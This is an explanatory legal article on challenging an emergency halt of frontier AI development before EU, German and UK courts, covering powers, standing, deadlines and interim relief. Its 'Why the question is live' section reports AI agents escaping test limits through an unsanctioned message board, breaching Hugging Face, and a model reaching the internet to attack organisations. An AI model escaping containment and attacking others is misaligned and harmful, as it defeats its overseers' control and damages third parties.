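# Challenging an Emergency Halt of AI Development in European Courts

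## Who could order a halt in Europe, and what courts can do about it

A halt order is a binding instruction by a public authority to stop training, running or supplying an AI model, or to shut down a data centre that does so. A developer that received one in Europe could seek judicial review, in which judges would examine whether the authority had acted lawfully, not whether it had chosen the best policy. No European court has yet ruled on an emergency halt of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), so lawyers have to argue from related cases about COVID-19 business closures, precautionary product bans, national-security orders against companies, and digital services.

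No European state has a statute written for halting frontier AI development either. An authority that wanted to stop a training run now would have to use a power designed for another purpose, and the lawsuit would largely be about how well that power fits a training run.

### The powers an authority could use

Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, is the nearest thing to a purpose-built power to order a halt. It concerns general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may request the provider of such a model to comply with its duties under the Act, or to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It may also request measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the Union.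 Before the Commission makes any of these requests, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, may open a dialogue with the provider, and the Commission may make commitments that the provider offers there binding. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request. Whether the provider may challenge the request itself, or must wait for the fine, is open to argument.

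Restriction, withdrawal and recall all apply to the supply of a model, which comes after training. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development from the Act's scope until a provider places the model on the market or puts it into service. The Commission would therefore have a fairly strong case for withdrawing a released model, but a much weaker one for stopping a training run whose model nobody outside the company had used. Its best reply is probably that providers of the riskiest models must manage systemic risk over the model's whole life cycle, a reading with some support in the Act's recitals.

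A national authority would turn to older and broader laws. Each of Germany's sixteen federal states (Länder) has a police and public-order law with a general clause that lets authorities take the measures necessary against a concrete danger to public safety. France has a 1955 statute on states of emergency. National authorities could also use economic and security legislation. In September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to gain a veto over major decisions at the chipmaker Nexperia. Unlike the Commission, national authorities would face the objection that Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. They could answer that national security remains each member state's own responsibility under the EU treaties.

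In the United Kingdom, the government may make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and lapse after at most 30 days, though the government may make new ones. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers strong powers over takeovers and purchases of sensitive assets, but they could use those powers against a training run only if it involved such a deal. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would add a power to give national-security directions to the operators regulated under it, including large data centres. A proposal for a dedicated AI shutdown power has so far failed.

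### Why the question is live

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to a letter from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), several OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

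Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to earlier press reports recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office had held its enforcement powers only since 2 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

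By early December the inquiry was close to a more formal stage. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or delay the decision until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Proceedings could end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. A developer can keep training during both a request for information and an investigation, since neither is a halt order.

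The inquiry matters for halts mainly because its legal reach is disputed. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers cited by Constantin hold that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources disagree and say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, a stop on training under Article 93 looks very hard to defend, because training falls under the same exemption. If the Commission's side prevails, that still would not settle whether it could halt training. The models in these cases had done damage outside the companies, and a court could hold that the Act covers such cases but not a training run in which nothing had yet gone wrong.

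The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has examined the same incidents. Its report of 18 November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, is not a regulator and relies on developers' cooperation. The committee pointed out that cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The seventh of the ten gaps it identified, headed "Power to stop", is the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. Training comes under the fourth gap, together with containment and the use of models inside the company before release. The AI Act makes a similar division. Read literally, a power to halt deployment would let a minister withdraw a product from its users but not stop the next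 training run.

A committee report does not change the law, but the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), wrote in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and to intervene. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the committee's chair (Byrne, 2026), records that he also read from a new letter by the AI Security Institute. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. A government lawyer defending a halt would want to put that letter before the court, and the developer's lawyer would point to the words "highly uncertain".

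Geography limits all of these powers. As the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted, firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. Sceptics in the European Parliament made a similar point about the EU in Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). A European authority can act on computers within its territory and on access to its market, but it cannot switch off a data centre in Texas.

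### The layers of law and their courts

A halted developer would invoke several bodies of law at once, and they do not all bind the same authorities.

National constitutions come first in most member states. Germany's Basic Law protects occupational freedom and property, and guarantees the right to challenge any act of public authority in court. Administrative courts apply it in ordinary cases, and the Federal Constitutional Court is the final authority on its meaning. The UK has no single constitutional document, and its courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

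The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the Charter) always binds EU bodies, and it binds member states when they implement EU law. It is therefore the main catalogue of rights that applies to a Commission halt, and the EU courts in Luxembourg apply it. The General Court hears a company's case first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. National courts also apply the Charter within its scope, but they may not declare an EU act invalid. The Court of Justice reserved that power to itself in its 1987 *Foto-Frost* judgment, so a national judge who doubts that an EU act is valid has to refer the question to Luxembourg. The Charter's role in a challenge to a German order depends on whether the authority was implementing EU law. That can be hard to determine when a Land invokes its own police law against a company that the AI Act also regulates.

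The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) is a treaty that binds 46 states, including the UK, but the EU itself has not joined it. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the Convention. It takes a case only after the applicant has used the remedies available at home, so it usually rules years after the events. Its case law matters much sooner, because national judges follow it and the Charter gives rights that correspond to Convention rights the same meaning.

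In the UK, a developer would claim those rights under the Human Rights Act 1998, which makes it unlawful for a public authority to violate a Convention right. British judges can set aside a minister's order or regulations on that ground, but they can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, and the Act stays in force until Parliament changes it. The Charter ceased to be part of UK law at the end of 2020. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the UK's rules on AI as "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate them. The committee was worried about people harmed by AI systems, but a developer would face the same confusion in working out which authority could lawfully give it orders.

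### What a court can do

In the first week, a developer most wants the court to suspend the halt. Suspension is a form of interim relief, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. It does not settle whether the halt was lawful. The judge provisionally assesses the merits and weighs the harm of keeping the halt in place against the harm of letting the model run, often within days or weeks and on incomplete evidence.

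If the developer wins the full case, the court can annul the order (British lawyers say "quash"). An annulled Commission decision counts as void from the beginning. But an authority that lost because it failed to hear the developer first can often hold the hearing and issue the same order again. A full case in the General Court also commonly takes more than a year, so a two-month halt would expire long before the judgment.

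A court may be able to declare that an expired order was unlawful. German administrative courts do so if the claimant has a legitimate interest in the answer, for example because the authority might repeat the order. Strasbourg judgments are similar. The court finds that a state violated the Convention, and the state must then act on the finding, but the court does not itself quash the measure. A declaration does not restart development, but it can help the claimant in a later dispute over renewal of the order or compensation.

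Finally, a court may award compensation, but a finding that the halt was unlawful is not enough by itself. The EU pays only for a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and English law has no general right to damages for unlawful administrative action. German law goes further in one respect. Under the doctrine of special sacrifice, the state may owe compensation even for a lawful measure if it singled someone out to bear a heavy burden for the public good.

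### The example order

A hypothetical case makes these rules easier to compare; no authority has issued such an order. A developer is training a new model in a data centre in Germany. An authority orders it to stop the run for 60 days and reserves the right to renew the order. The authority says the model might escape the developer's control, but the developer disputes the risk. The stop costs the developer €4 million a day, or €240 million over the 60 days. Its corporate group has a yearly turnover of €30 billion.

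The order comes in three variants, and in the third the data centre stands in England.

| | Commission | German authority | UK minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Article 93 of the AI Act | General clause in a Land's public-order law | Emergency regulations under the 2004 Act |
| Main source of rights | The Charter | The Basic Law and the ECHR; the Charter if the authority is implementing EU law | The ECHR, through the Human Rights Act |
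| First court | General Court, Luxembourg | Administrative court | High Court, London |

The developer will stress that a 60-day halt costs it €240 million, and the authority will stress that this is 0.8% of the group's yearly turnover. In the Commission variant, a fine of 3% would come to €900 million, nearly four times the cost of obeying for 60 days. But if the Commission renewed the order three times, the halt would last 240 days and cost €960 million, more than the maximum fine. A developer might then be tempted to keep training and pay the fine. The Commission could do little else, because it has no officers to send into a data centre, whereas a German authority does and could seal the building. The British minister would need two sets of emergency regulations for a 60-day halt, because each set lapses after 30 days, and the developer could challenge each.

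## Choosing the court and meeting its time limits

A halted developer first has to identify which act it is challenging, because the court and the deadline depend on who issued the order. It must challenge a Commission measure in the EU courts in Luxembourg and a German order in a German administrative court, even if the Commission urged the German authority to act. If both have acted, the developer may need two lawsuits.

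### When a Commission request counts as a decision

Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows companies, including those from outside the EU, to ask the General Court to annul an EU body's act if the act has binding legal effects. The standard test comes from the Court of Justice's *IBM/Commission* (1981), which held that a company can challenge a measure that binds it and distinctly changes its legal position. The test looks at the measure's substance, not its form, and a step that merely prepares a later decision fails. In December 1980 the Commission had told the American computer maker IBM that it had opened a competition case and sent it a statement of objections, which lists the charges a company may answer before the Commission decides. IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul both steps and lost. The statement of objections did not oblige IBM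 to change how it sold its machines, and IBM could raise all its complaints by challenging the final decision.

An Article 93 request is harder to classify. In the European Commission's online text of *Article 93*, the Commission "may request" measures, whereas it makes a provider's commitments binding "by decision". The Commission's lawyers could argue from this contrast that the legislature did not intend a request to be binding. They could add that the Commission cannot fine a provider for ignoring a request until it has sent the provider preliminary findings and heard its answer, as the European Commission's text of *Article 101* requires. The provider can then challenge the fine, and the EU courts may cancel, reduce or increase it. On this view, a request is a preparatory step, like the statement of objections sent to IBM.

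An older case helps the developer. Belgian, Dutch and German cement producers had notified the Commission of an agreement between them, and the notification protected them from fines. In January 1966 the Commission's head of competition wrote that this protection would end when they received the letter. The Commission called the letter an opinion, but the Court of Justice (1967) held in *Cimenteries* that it was a decision and annulled it. The judges reasoned that without review at that stage, the companies would have had to risk a fine or give up an agreement they might have been able to defend. The Commission could then have avoided making a final decision through "the efficacy of the mere threat of a fine".

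The developer in the example order faces much the same choice, between stopping the run and risking the fine. The request also changes its legal position, because failing to comply with a requested measure is a separate ground for a fine under Article 101. The analogy is imperfect, since the cement producers lost an immunity that the developer never had, but becoming liable to a new fine is probably just as distinct a change in legal position.

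The Commission's own usage supports this reading. According to a recital of the AI Act reproduced by Springlex (2024), the duties of model providers should be "enforceable" through such requests. The rules of procedure in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) include a "decision requesting access" to a model for evaluation, so a request can evidently also be a decision. When a journalist asked about the escaped agents on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A remark to the press has little legal weight, and the wording of the actual letter would matter far more. The developer can very probably challenge a letter that names a measure, sets a date and refers to the fine, but it could not challenge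 an invitation to a dialogue.

A letter's heading does little to settle whether a provider can challenge the letter. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office headed its first letters to providers, sent on 24 August, "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company generally cannot challenge a simple request, because it faces no fine for leaving the request unanswered. Article 101 of the AI Act does not exempt simple requests from fines, so even these letters might be open to challenge.

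The *IBM* judgment also left open whether a company could challenge a preparatory step that lacked even the appearance of legality. A developer asked to stop a training run could point to the Act's exemption for research and development, but the Act may still cover models that a company never releases, as *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues. As long as that reading is arguable, the developer could hardly claim that the request lacked even the appearance of legality.

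In an emergency the Commission might avoid the problem by choosing another instrument. Since August, Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation has allowed it to order interim measures "by decision" if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, and it may keep a model off the market. The text does not mention training, though the list of measures is open-ended. A developer could certainly challenge such a decision. In the same action it could argue, under Article 277 TFEU, that the implementing regulation is invalid, even though the deadline for challenging that regulation directly passed in October.

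### Two months and ten days

A developer has two months from the day it receives the decision to bring an annulment action. The General Court's rules add ten days for distance, wherever the applicant is based. *Direct Actions before the General Court* (Mertel, 2023) points out that nobody can extend the period further, because the Treaty sets it. In *RF v Commission*, the applicant received the decision on 19 September 2016, and the Court of Justice calculated that its time ran out at midnight on 29 November.

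If the Commission notified the example order on 5 January 2027 with immediate effect, the halt would end on 5 March and the time for suing on 15 March. The developer could therefore sue in time but after the halt had run its full 60 days. To seek suspension of the halt, it would in practice have to file the main action within days, because the General Court considers a request for suspension only from someone who has also brought that action. The application may not exceed 50 pages and must contain the legal arguments, because the court admits few new ones later. If the Commission renewed the halt, the developer could extend its pending action to the renewal.

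Even an accelerated judgment would come too late to restart the run. The fastest close comparison is RT France's challenge to the EU's ban on its broadcasts. The Russian state-backed broadcaster sued in early March 2022 and received a judgment on 27 July, according to the chronology in European Sources Online's *CJEU Case T-125/22*. (CJEU is the collective name of the two Luxembourg courts.) The General Court used its expedited procedure, according to the CJEU's *Press Release No 132/22* (2022). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, waited eight months for a ruling on its designation as a "gatekeeper" under the EU's digital-competition rules, and then appealed, according to eucrim's *Case T-1077/23*.

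Once the halt has expired, the developer must also show that it still has an interest in annulment, for example because the halt might be repeated or because the developer plans to claim damages.

### Challenging a national order

In Germany the usual deadline is one month from notification of the order. In some Länder the developer must first lodge an objection with the authority, while others have largely abolished that step. If the order lacks correct information about remedies, the developer has a year. The developer also has a year if the Land acts by regulation, but that case starts in the higher administrative court. The Länder used regulations to close businesses during the pandemic. The Netherlands allows six weeks and France two months.

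A German court can annul a German order, including for breach of EU law. If the judges are unsure what the AI Act means, for instance whether the Commission's exclusive powers rule out such an order, Article 267 TFEU lets them refer the question to the Court of Justice. A court of last instance normally must do so. The Court of Justice interprets the Act, and the German court then decides the case. A reference takes well over a year on average, so a lower court asked to lift a 60-day halt has little reason to make one before ruling on suspension.

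The position changes if the German order rests on an EU act, for instance if the Land sealed the data centre to carry out a Commission decision. The leading case is *Foto-Frost v Hauptzollamt Lübeck-Ost* (1987). German customs officials had failed to collect duty on East German binoculars imported by Foto-Frost. They thought the company should not have to pay it afterwards, but the Commission decided that it should. The finance court in Hamburg doubted that decision and asked the Court of Justice whether it could declare it invalid itself. The Court of Justice held that a national court may uphold an EU act but may not declare one invalid, because the same act might then be void in Hamburg and binding in Paris. It also reasoned that EU institutions can defend their acts in Luxembourg. It then declared the Commission's decision invalid, so the importer won more than four years after that decision.

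*Foto-Frost* did not rule out temporary orders. In *Atlanta* (Case C-465/93, 1995), the Court of Justice confirmed that national courts may temporarily set aside EU rules on strict conditions, one of which is that they refer the question of validity to the Court of Justice.

A developer that misses the deadline for suing in Luxembourg cannot use this route instead. In *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf* (1994), a German textile company knew of a Commission decision against it and of its right to sue, but missed the deadline. The Court of Justice held that the company could no longer dispute the decision's validity in a German court. A developer that receives a Commission request of uncertain status should therefore sue in Luxembourg within the two months, even though the General Court may reject the action as premature.

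### Why Strasbourg comes last

An applicant to the European Court of Human Rights must first use the effective domestic remedies, then apply within four months of the final decision. For a German order, those remedies normally include a complaint to the Federal Constitutional Court. An applicant cannot challenge a Commission order directly in Strasbourg because the EU has not joined the European Convention on Human Rights.

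The Court applied this rule strictly to an emergency measure in *Communauté genevoise d'action syndicale v. Switzerland* (2023). In spring 2020 the Swiss government banned public gatherings because of COVID-19, and a Geneva trade-union association gave up its May Day demonstration. The association went straight to Strasbourg, arguing that no Swiss court could have reviewed the ban in time. A seven-judge chamber agreed and found a violation of the freedom of assembly by four votes to three. The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, then rejected the case as inadmissible by twelve votes to five, because the association could have applied for permission to demonstrate and challenged a refusal, and Swiss judges could then have examined the ban itself. The Grand Chamber considered it even more important in an unprecedented emergency that national authorities first weigh the competing interests.

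The same answer would apply if a developer argued that 60 days were too short for a German court to help. The developer should ask the court to suspend the halt, raise its Convention rights from the start and continue the case after the halt ends.

The Strasbourg court can also order interim measures, but it reserves them for an imminent risk of irreparable harm, typically to people facing deportation to a country where they might suffer torture or death. Companies have occasionally obtained them when the independence of the press was at stake. In 2017 the Court asked Georgia to suspend a judgment that transferred ownership of the television channel Rustavi 2. The developer's request would almost certainly fail, because money can repair a loss of €4 million a day.

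### Others hit by the halt

The addressee of a Commission decision may always challenge it. Anyone else must normally show direct and individual concern. Concern is direct if the measure itself changes a person's legal position and leaves whoever carries it out no real discretion. The Court of Justice set the test for individual concern in *Plaumann & Co. v Commission of the European Economic Community* (1963), which requires the decision to distinguish the person from everyone else as clearly as it does the addressee. Plaumann, a Hamburg company that imported clementines, challenged the Commission's refusal to let Germany lower the customs duty on them. Its challenge failed because anyone could take up the same trade.

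Legal writers have criticised this strictness for half a century, as Peers and Costa recount. Since 2009 the Treaty has required applicants to show only direct concern when they challenge a "regulatory act" that needs no implementing measures. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), a challenge to the EU's restrictions on trade in seal products, the Court of Justice held that this exception does not cover legislation. But the exception could cover a general Commission ban on training runs above a certain size, and each affected developer could sue without passing the *Plaumann* test.

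Of the outsiders, the owner of the data centre has the best chance. If the order requires the owner to cut the power, the owner is an addressee. If it binds only the developer, the owner loses income but no legal right, and would probably fail in Luxembourg. Three Dutch internet providers were in an intermediate position when they challenged the EU's ban on the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik (Ó Fathaigh, 2022, *Dutch coalition of ISPs and media organisations initiate proceedings against EU Council*). The ban was aimed at the broadcasters, but the providers had to help enforce it. The General Court accepted for the sake of argument that providers may have a right to pass on information, and tested the ban against the Charter (EU Law Live, 2025, *EU Sanctions against Disinformation and War Propaganda*). The providers lost in the CJEU's *A2B Connect and Others v Council* (2025), nearly three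 years after they sued. A German court requires claimants to show a possible violation of their own rights, which an owner can easily do if the police have sealed its building.

Customers waiting for the model would fail the *Plaumann* test, since anyone can become a customer. Shareholders would also have difficulty. In *ECB v Trasta Komercbanka* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the withdrawal of a Latvian bank's licence did not directly concern its shareholders, because it reduced the value of their shares without changing their rights. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar approach in *Albert and Others v. Hungary* (2020), with exceptions such as closely held companies. Researchers employed to work on the halted run would have difficulty separating their complaint from their employer's. A university team whose own experiment was stopped by the order could at least invoke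 its freedom of research in a German court. People without standing of their own may sometimes join the developer's case in support, but they cannot continue it if the developer settles. In Luxembourg, they must have an interest in the result to join.

The durations below are rough figures for a full case at first instance, without any request for suspension.

| | Commission | German authority | UK minister |
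|---|---|---|---|
| Court | General Court, Luxembourg | Administrative court | High Court, London |
| Deadline | Two months and ten days from notification | One month from notification | Promptly, and within three months at most |
| Usual duration | About 18 months; five to eight if expedited | One to two years | Six months to a year; weeks if expedited |
| Strasbourg afterwards | No direct application against the EU | Within four months of the final domestic decision; usually takes years | Within four months of the final domestic decision; usually takes years |

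## Asking the EU courts to suspend a halt

A developer that challenges a halt in the EU courts must keep obeying it unless the court orders otherwise, because EU acts count as lawful until a court annuls them. The court can suspend the challenged act under Article 278 TFEU and prescribe other temporary measures under Article 279. The president of the General Court normally decides such requests alone, often without a hearing, and suspends an act only in exceptional cases.

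### The three conditions

The developer's case must look arguable at first sight, which lawyers call a prima facie case. Suspension must also be urgent, meaning that without it the developer would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. Finally, the developer's interest in suspension must outweigh the interest in applying the order at once. The court's president can examine these conditions in any order and will refuse suspension if the developer fails any of them.

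A prima facie case is the easiest of the three conditions to show. According to the General Court's *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023), one argument is enough if it raises a major disagreement that the judge cannot resolve in a quick examination. Whether the AI Act covers training is almost certainly such a disagreement. The Commission might object that nobody can challenge an Article 93 request, but at this stage the objection succeeds only if the main action is clearly inadmissible.

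Many applications fail because they don't show urgency. The developer has to prove with documents that the harm is probable, and it must set out the essential facts in the application itself, not in an annexed expert report. The harm must also be to the developer itself. If hospitals were waiting for the model, the president would consider their losses only when weighing the interests.

### Getting a ruling before the halt expires

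Even an interim ruling can come too late for a 60-day halt. The table covers five applications. In the General Court's *WebGroup Czech Republic v Commission* (2024), the operator of the pornography site XVideos tried to avoid publishing a register of its advertisements. Poland asked the Court of Justice to suspend the provisional application of a trade agreement with the South American Mercosur countries, as described in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026).

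| Applicant | Applied | Ruling | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT France | 8 March 2022 | 30 March 2022 | 22 | Refused |
| Amazon | 6 July 2023 | 27 September 2023 | 83 | Granted in part, later reversed |
| ByteDance | 20 November 2023 | 9 February 2024 | 81 | Refused |
| XVideos | 1 March 2024 | 12 July 2024 | 133 | Refused |
| Poland | 10 May 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 142 | Refused |

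Only RT France received its ruling within 60 days. A developer should therefore also ask for an immediate suspension under Article 157(2) of the General Court's rules of procedure, which lets the president suspend an act before the other side has answered, and change or cancel the suspension later. Amazon asked for such an order in case the president could not rule by 1 August 2023. The court's vice-president granted it on 28 July, and it lasted until the ruling in September. The Commission had replied before the vice-president granted the order, so the decision did not have to rest on Amazon's account alone.

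A halted developer would find it harder than Amazon did to get a temporary suspension. Amazon's only delayed a publication, whereas the developer's would let the training run that the Commission considers dangerous restart. The president would more likely give the Commission a few days to answer than suspend the halt without hearing from it.

The developer can also ask for the expedited procedure, which gives the main case priority and usually limits each side to one written pleading. ByteDance used it and got its judgment in eight months. Apple, which the Commission designated as a gatekeeper on the same day as ByteDance in September 2023, waited until July 2026 for its judgment, according to JURIST's *EU General Court upholds Apple’s gatekeeper designation under Digital Markets Act* (2026). But expediting the case can weaken a request for suspension, because the applicant has less time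 to suffer irreparable harm. The president made this point against ByteDance.

### What ByteDance failed to prove

ByteDance was designated under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, and had to comply with duties under the Act from 6 March 2024. It asked the president of the General Court (2024) to suspend some of these duties and made two main complaints.

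ByteDance first said that it would have to reveal how it profiles TikTok's users. The president answered that the full audited description would go only to the Commission and the EU's data-protection board, which must keep it confidential. ByteDance would write the public overview itself and could leave out business secrets. It also had not specified what the secret information was or how much it was worth to competitors.

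ByteDance also objected to a rule against combining users' data across services without their consent. It said the rule would delay its entry into a new market (the published order omits which one) until that market had tipped irreversibly towards others. The president found this hypothetical. ByteDance assumed that many users would refuse consent but gave no evidence of how they would behave. It supplied "practically no figures, from accounts or otherwise", and did not show that it would be unable to catch up after a delay. It also claimed that its loss was impossible to quantify, although it had produced an estimate.

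The president therefore dismissed the application for lack of urgency, without deciding whether ByteDance had an arguable case or weighing the interests. The main action also failed. According to Lawyers Week, the General Court found that the Commission had made some errors in assessing ByteDance's arguments, but that these did not make the decision unlawful.

The president also pointed out that ByteDance had never asked the Commission to suspend the data rules, as the Digital Markets Act allows when compliance endangers a company's viability in the EU. The AI Act has no matching provision, but a developer should probably still write to the Commission first, if only to show the judge that it had tried. It should not expect much, since in August 2025 the Commission rejected a request by Apple to suspend duties under the Digital Markets Act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission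 rejects Apple’s requests for annulment of interoperability decisions*.

A halted developer would have one advantage over ByteDance, because it would already be suffering harm. It could show the judge a stopped training run and costs of €4 million a day. But these losses are financial and the EU could repay them, which weakens the case for suspending the halt.

### When compensation is not enough

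The EU courts rarely treat a financial loss as irreparable, because a company that wins its case can claim damages afterwards. Such claims are hard to win, but in *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), the vice-president of the Court of Justice of the European Union held that doubt about a later damages claim does not in itself make a loss irreparable.

The clearest exception is when a company would probably collapse before the judgment. The president looks at the finances of the whole group, since a rich parent company can keep a subsidiary in business. XVideos said that advertising was its only source of revenue, but it failed to prove that its survival was at risk because it gave no figures for its group.

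Loss of market share can also count, but the lost share must be large in relation to the company and its group. The company must also show that structural or legal obstacles would stop it winning back a significant part. Amazon failed this test when it challenged a duty to offer shoppers recommendations not based on profiling, imposed by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It put the possible damage at between $500 million and $3.8 billion. The president replied that Amazon had not even claimed that its viability was in danger, and that the loss could be quantified, since Amazon had estimated it.

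The chemical company Du Pont de Nemours won a suspension in 2007 (Case T-31/07 R). The Commission had approved its fungicide flusilazole for only 18 months and four crops. The court's president suspended both limits, accepting that Du Pont would lose customers to competing products and could not realistically win them back. The General Court dismissed the main action in April 2013, but by then Du Pont had been free of the limits for nearly six years.

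The third exception covers losses that nobody can measure, and applicants have had the most success with it in cases about disclosing secrets. Amazon had to publish a register of the advertisements on its site, including whom they targeted and how many people they reached. The president suspended the publication in 2023 because competitors could not unlearn what they read. On appeal, the vice-president of the Court of Justice agreed that the harm was irreparable, since nobody could trace who had read the register or work out what that had cost Amazon.

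The Commission has benefited from the same reasoning. According to Agence Europe, in 2025 it obtained a suspension of a judgment that would have made it reveal the names of its COVID-19 vaccine negotiators, because it could not have withdrawn the names once they were public. Google is now relying on a related argument. On 29 September 2026 it asked for an order to share its search data with OpenAI and rival search engines to be suspended, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The company says the harm would be irreversible, according to the headline of Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

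A halt alone reveals no secrets, so the developer could use the confidentiality argument only if the Commission also demanded the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. If the weights went only to officials, the Commission would answer, as it did in ByteDance's case, that its staff must keep such information confidential. An order to delete the weights would be much easier to suspend than a halt, because a developer can resume a paused training run from a saved copy of the weights, but not if that copy has been deleted.

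### When the public interest outweighs the harm

An applicant that proves irreparable harm can still be refused a suspension. The president of the General Court granted Amazon one, but the Commission appealed. In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice set the suspension aside because the General Court's president had not let the Commission answer some of Amazon's arguments. The vice-president then decided the application himself. He found that Amazon had an arguable case and had shown irreparable harm, but he refused the suspension because the balance of interests was against it.

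He reasoned that Amazon had to update the register continuously, so annulment would still protect its future advertising campaigns. Amazon did not claim that it might go out of business, and advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue. Suspension, meanwhile, could delay the aims of the Digital Services Act for years and give Amazon an advantage over other large platforms. The Commission had not even argued that suspension would permanently defeat those aims.

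Later applicants under the Act have also failed. In the XVideos case, the General Court's president followed the Amazon ruling, and the Court of Justice dismissed the operator's appeal on 25 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed appeal against suspension*. Pornhub's operator, Aylo, argued that disclosure could expose people who advertised on its site to harassment. It lost its appeal in September 2024 for lack of evidence, Digital Policy Alert reported. Amazon has since lost its main case in the General Court and appealed, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

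The Amazon ruling cites an older case about a danger to life. In March 1996, British scientists reported ten cases of a new form of a fatal brain disease and thought the most likely cause was exposure to BSE, a cattle disease. The Commission banned exports of British beef to all countries. The United Kingdom asked the Court of Justice to suspend the ban (Case C-180/96 R), but the Court refused that July. The judges accepted that part of the damage to Britain might be irreparable, but considered the possible harm to public health more serious because no later judgment could undo it.

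The president of what is now the General Court took a similar view in 1999. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would reach people. The president found that the manufacturer, Pfizer, had not proved irreparable harm, and added that public health would have taken priority even if it had. The court later upheld the ban under the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act before scientists have established how large a risk is.

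RT France's case shows that security can weigh as heavily as health. The broadcaster said that the 2022 ban threatened its survival and its employees' jobs. The president refused to suspend the ban, finding the evidence of RT France's finances insufficient and giving priority to protecting the EU from propaganda supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In July the General Court, sitting as a Grand Chamber, dismissed the main action as well. It considered the ban proportionate, partly because the ban was temporary, and accepted that in the circumstances the Council could impose it without hearing RT France first.

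Du Pont, by contrast, won even though the Commission relied on risks to health. Farmers had used flusilazole for about two decades, and the Commission had allowed 18 more months of sales, which made it hard to argue that the danger was too urgent to wait for a judgment. Citing health risks is therefore not always enough for an authority to defeat a request for suspension, although the courts demand less proof of danger from the authority than proof of harm from the applicant. Poland argued that the trade agreement would let in food grown with chemicals banned in the EU, but in September 2026 the Court of Justice refused a suspension because Poland had not sufficiently shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely.

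### The large developer and the start-up

In the example order, the halt costs €240 million, or about three days of the group's turnover. It does not threaten the group's survival, and the developer has calculated its loss to the nearest million. If the developer relied on this cost alone, it would almost certainly fail to show urgency. Renewals would not change that soon, since even a year of halts would cost less than 5% of the group's annual turnover.

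A start-up with one model and three months of cash has a much better case for suspension, because it might become insolvent before the court could give even an expedited judgment. It would need audited accounts, a cash-flow forecast and evidence that its owners and investors would not rescue it. If a large technology company held a controlling stake, the judge would probably ask about that company, but a small shareholder with no duty to help should matter less.

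The Commission would answer that the halt lasts two months and the start-up can survive for three. A future renewal is uncertain, and the courts reject claims of harm that depends on uncertain events. The start-up would therefore have to show either that renewal was likely, for instance because the Commission had set a condition that no developer could meet within 60 days, or that investors were already withdrawing. A letter from an investor who had cancelled a funding round because of the halt might be its best evidence.

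### Losing a lead

The large developer's best argument is probably that it would lose its lead over competitors. Customers who built their products on a competitor's model during the halt might never return, and nobody could calculate how many would have chosen the halted model. The law leaves some room for this argument, since Du Pont won partly on lost customers and ByteDance's claim that a market would tip failed for lack of proof.

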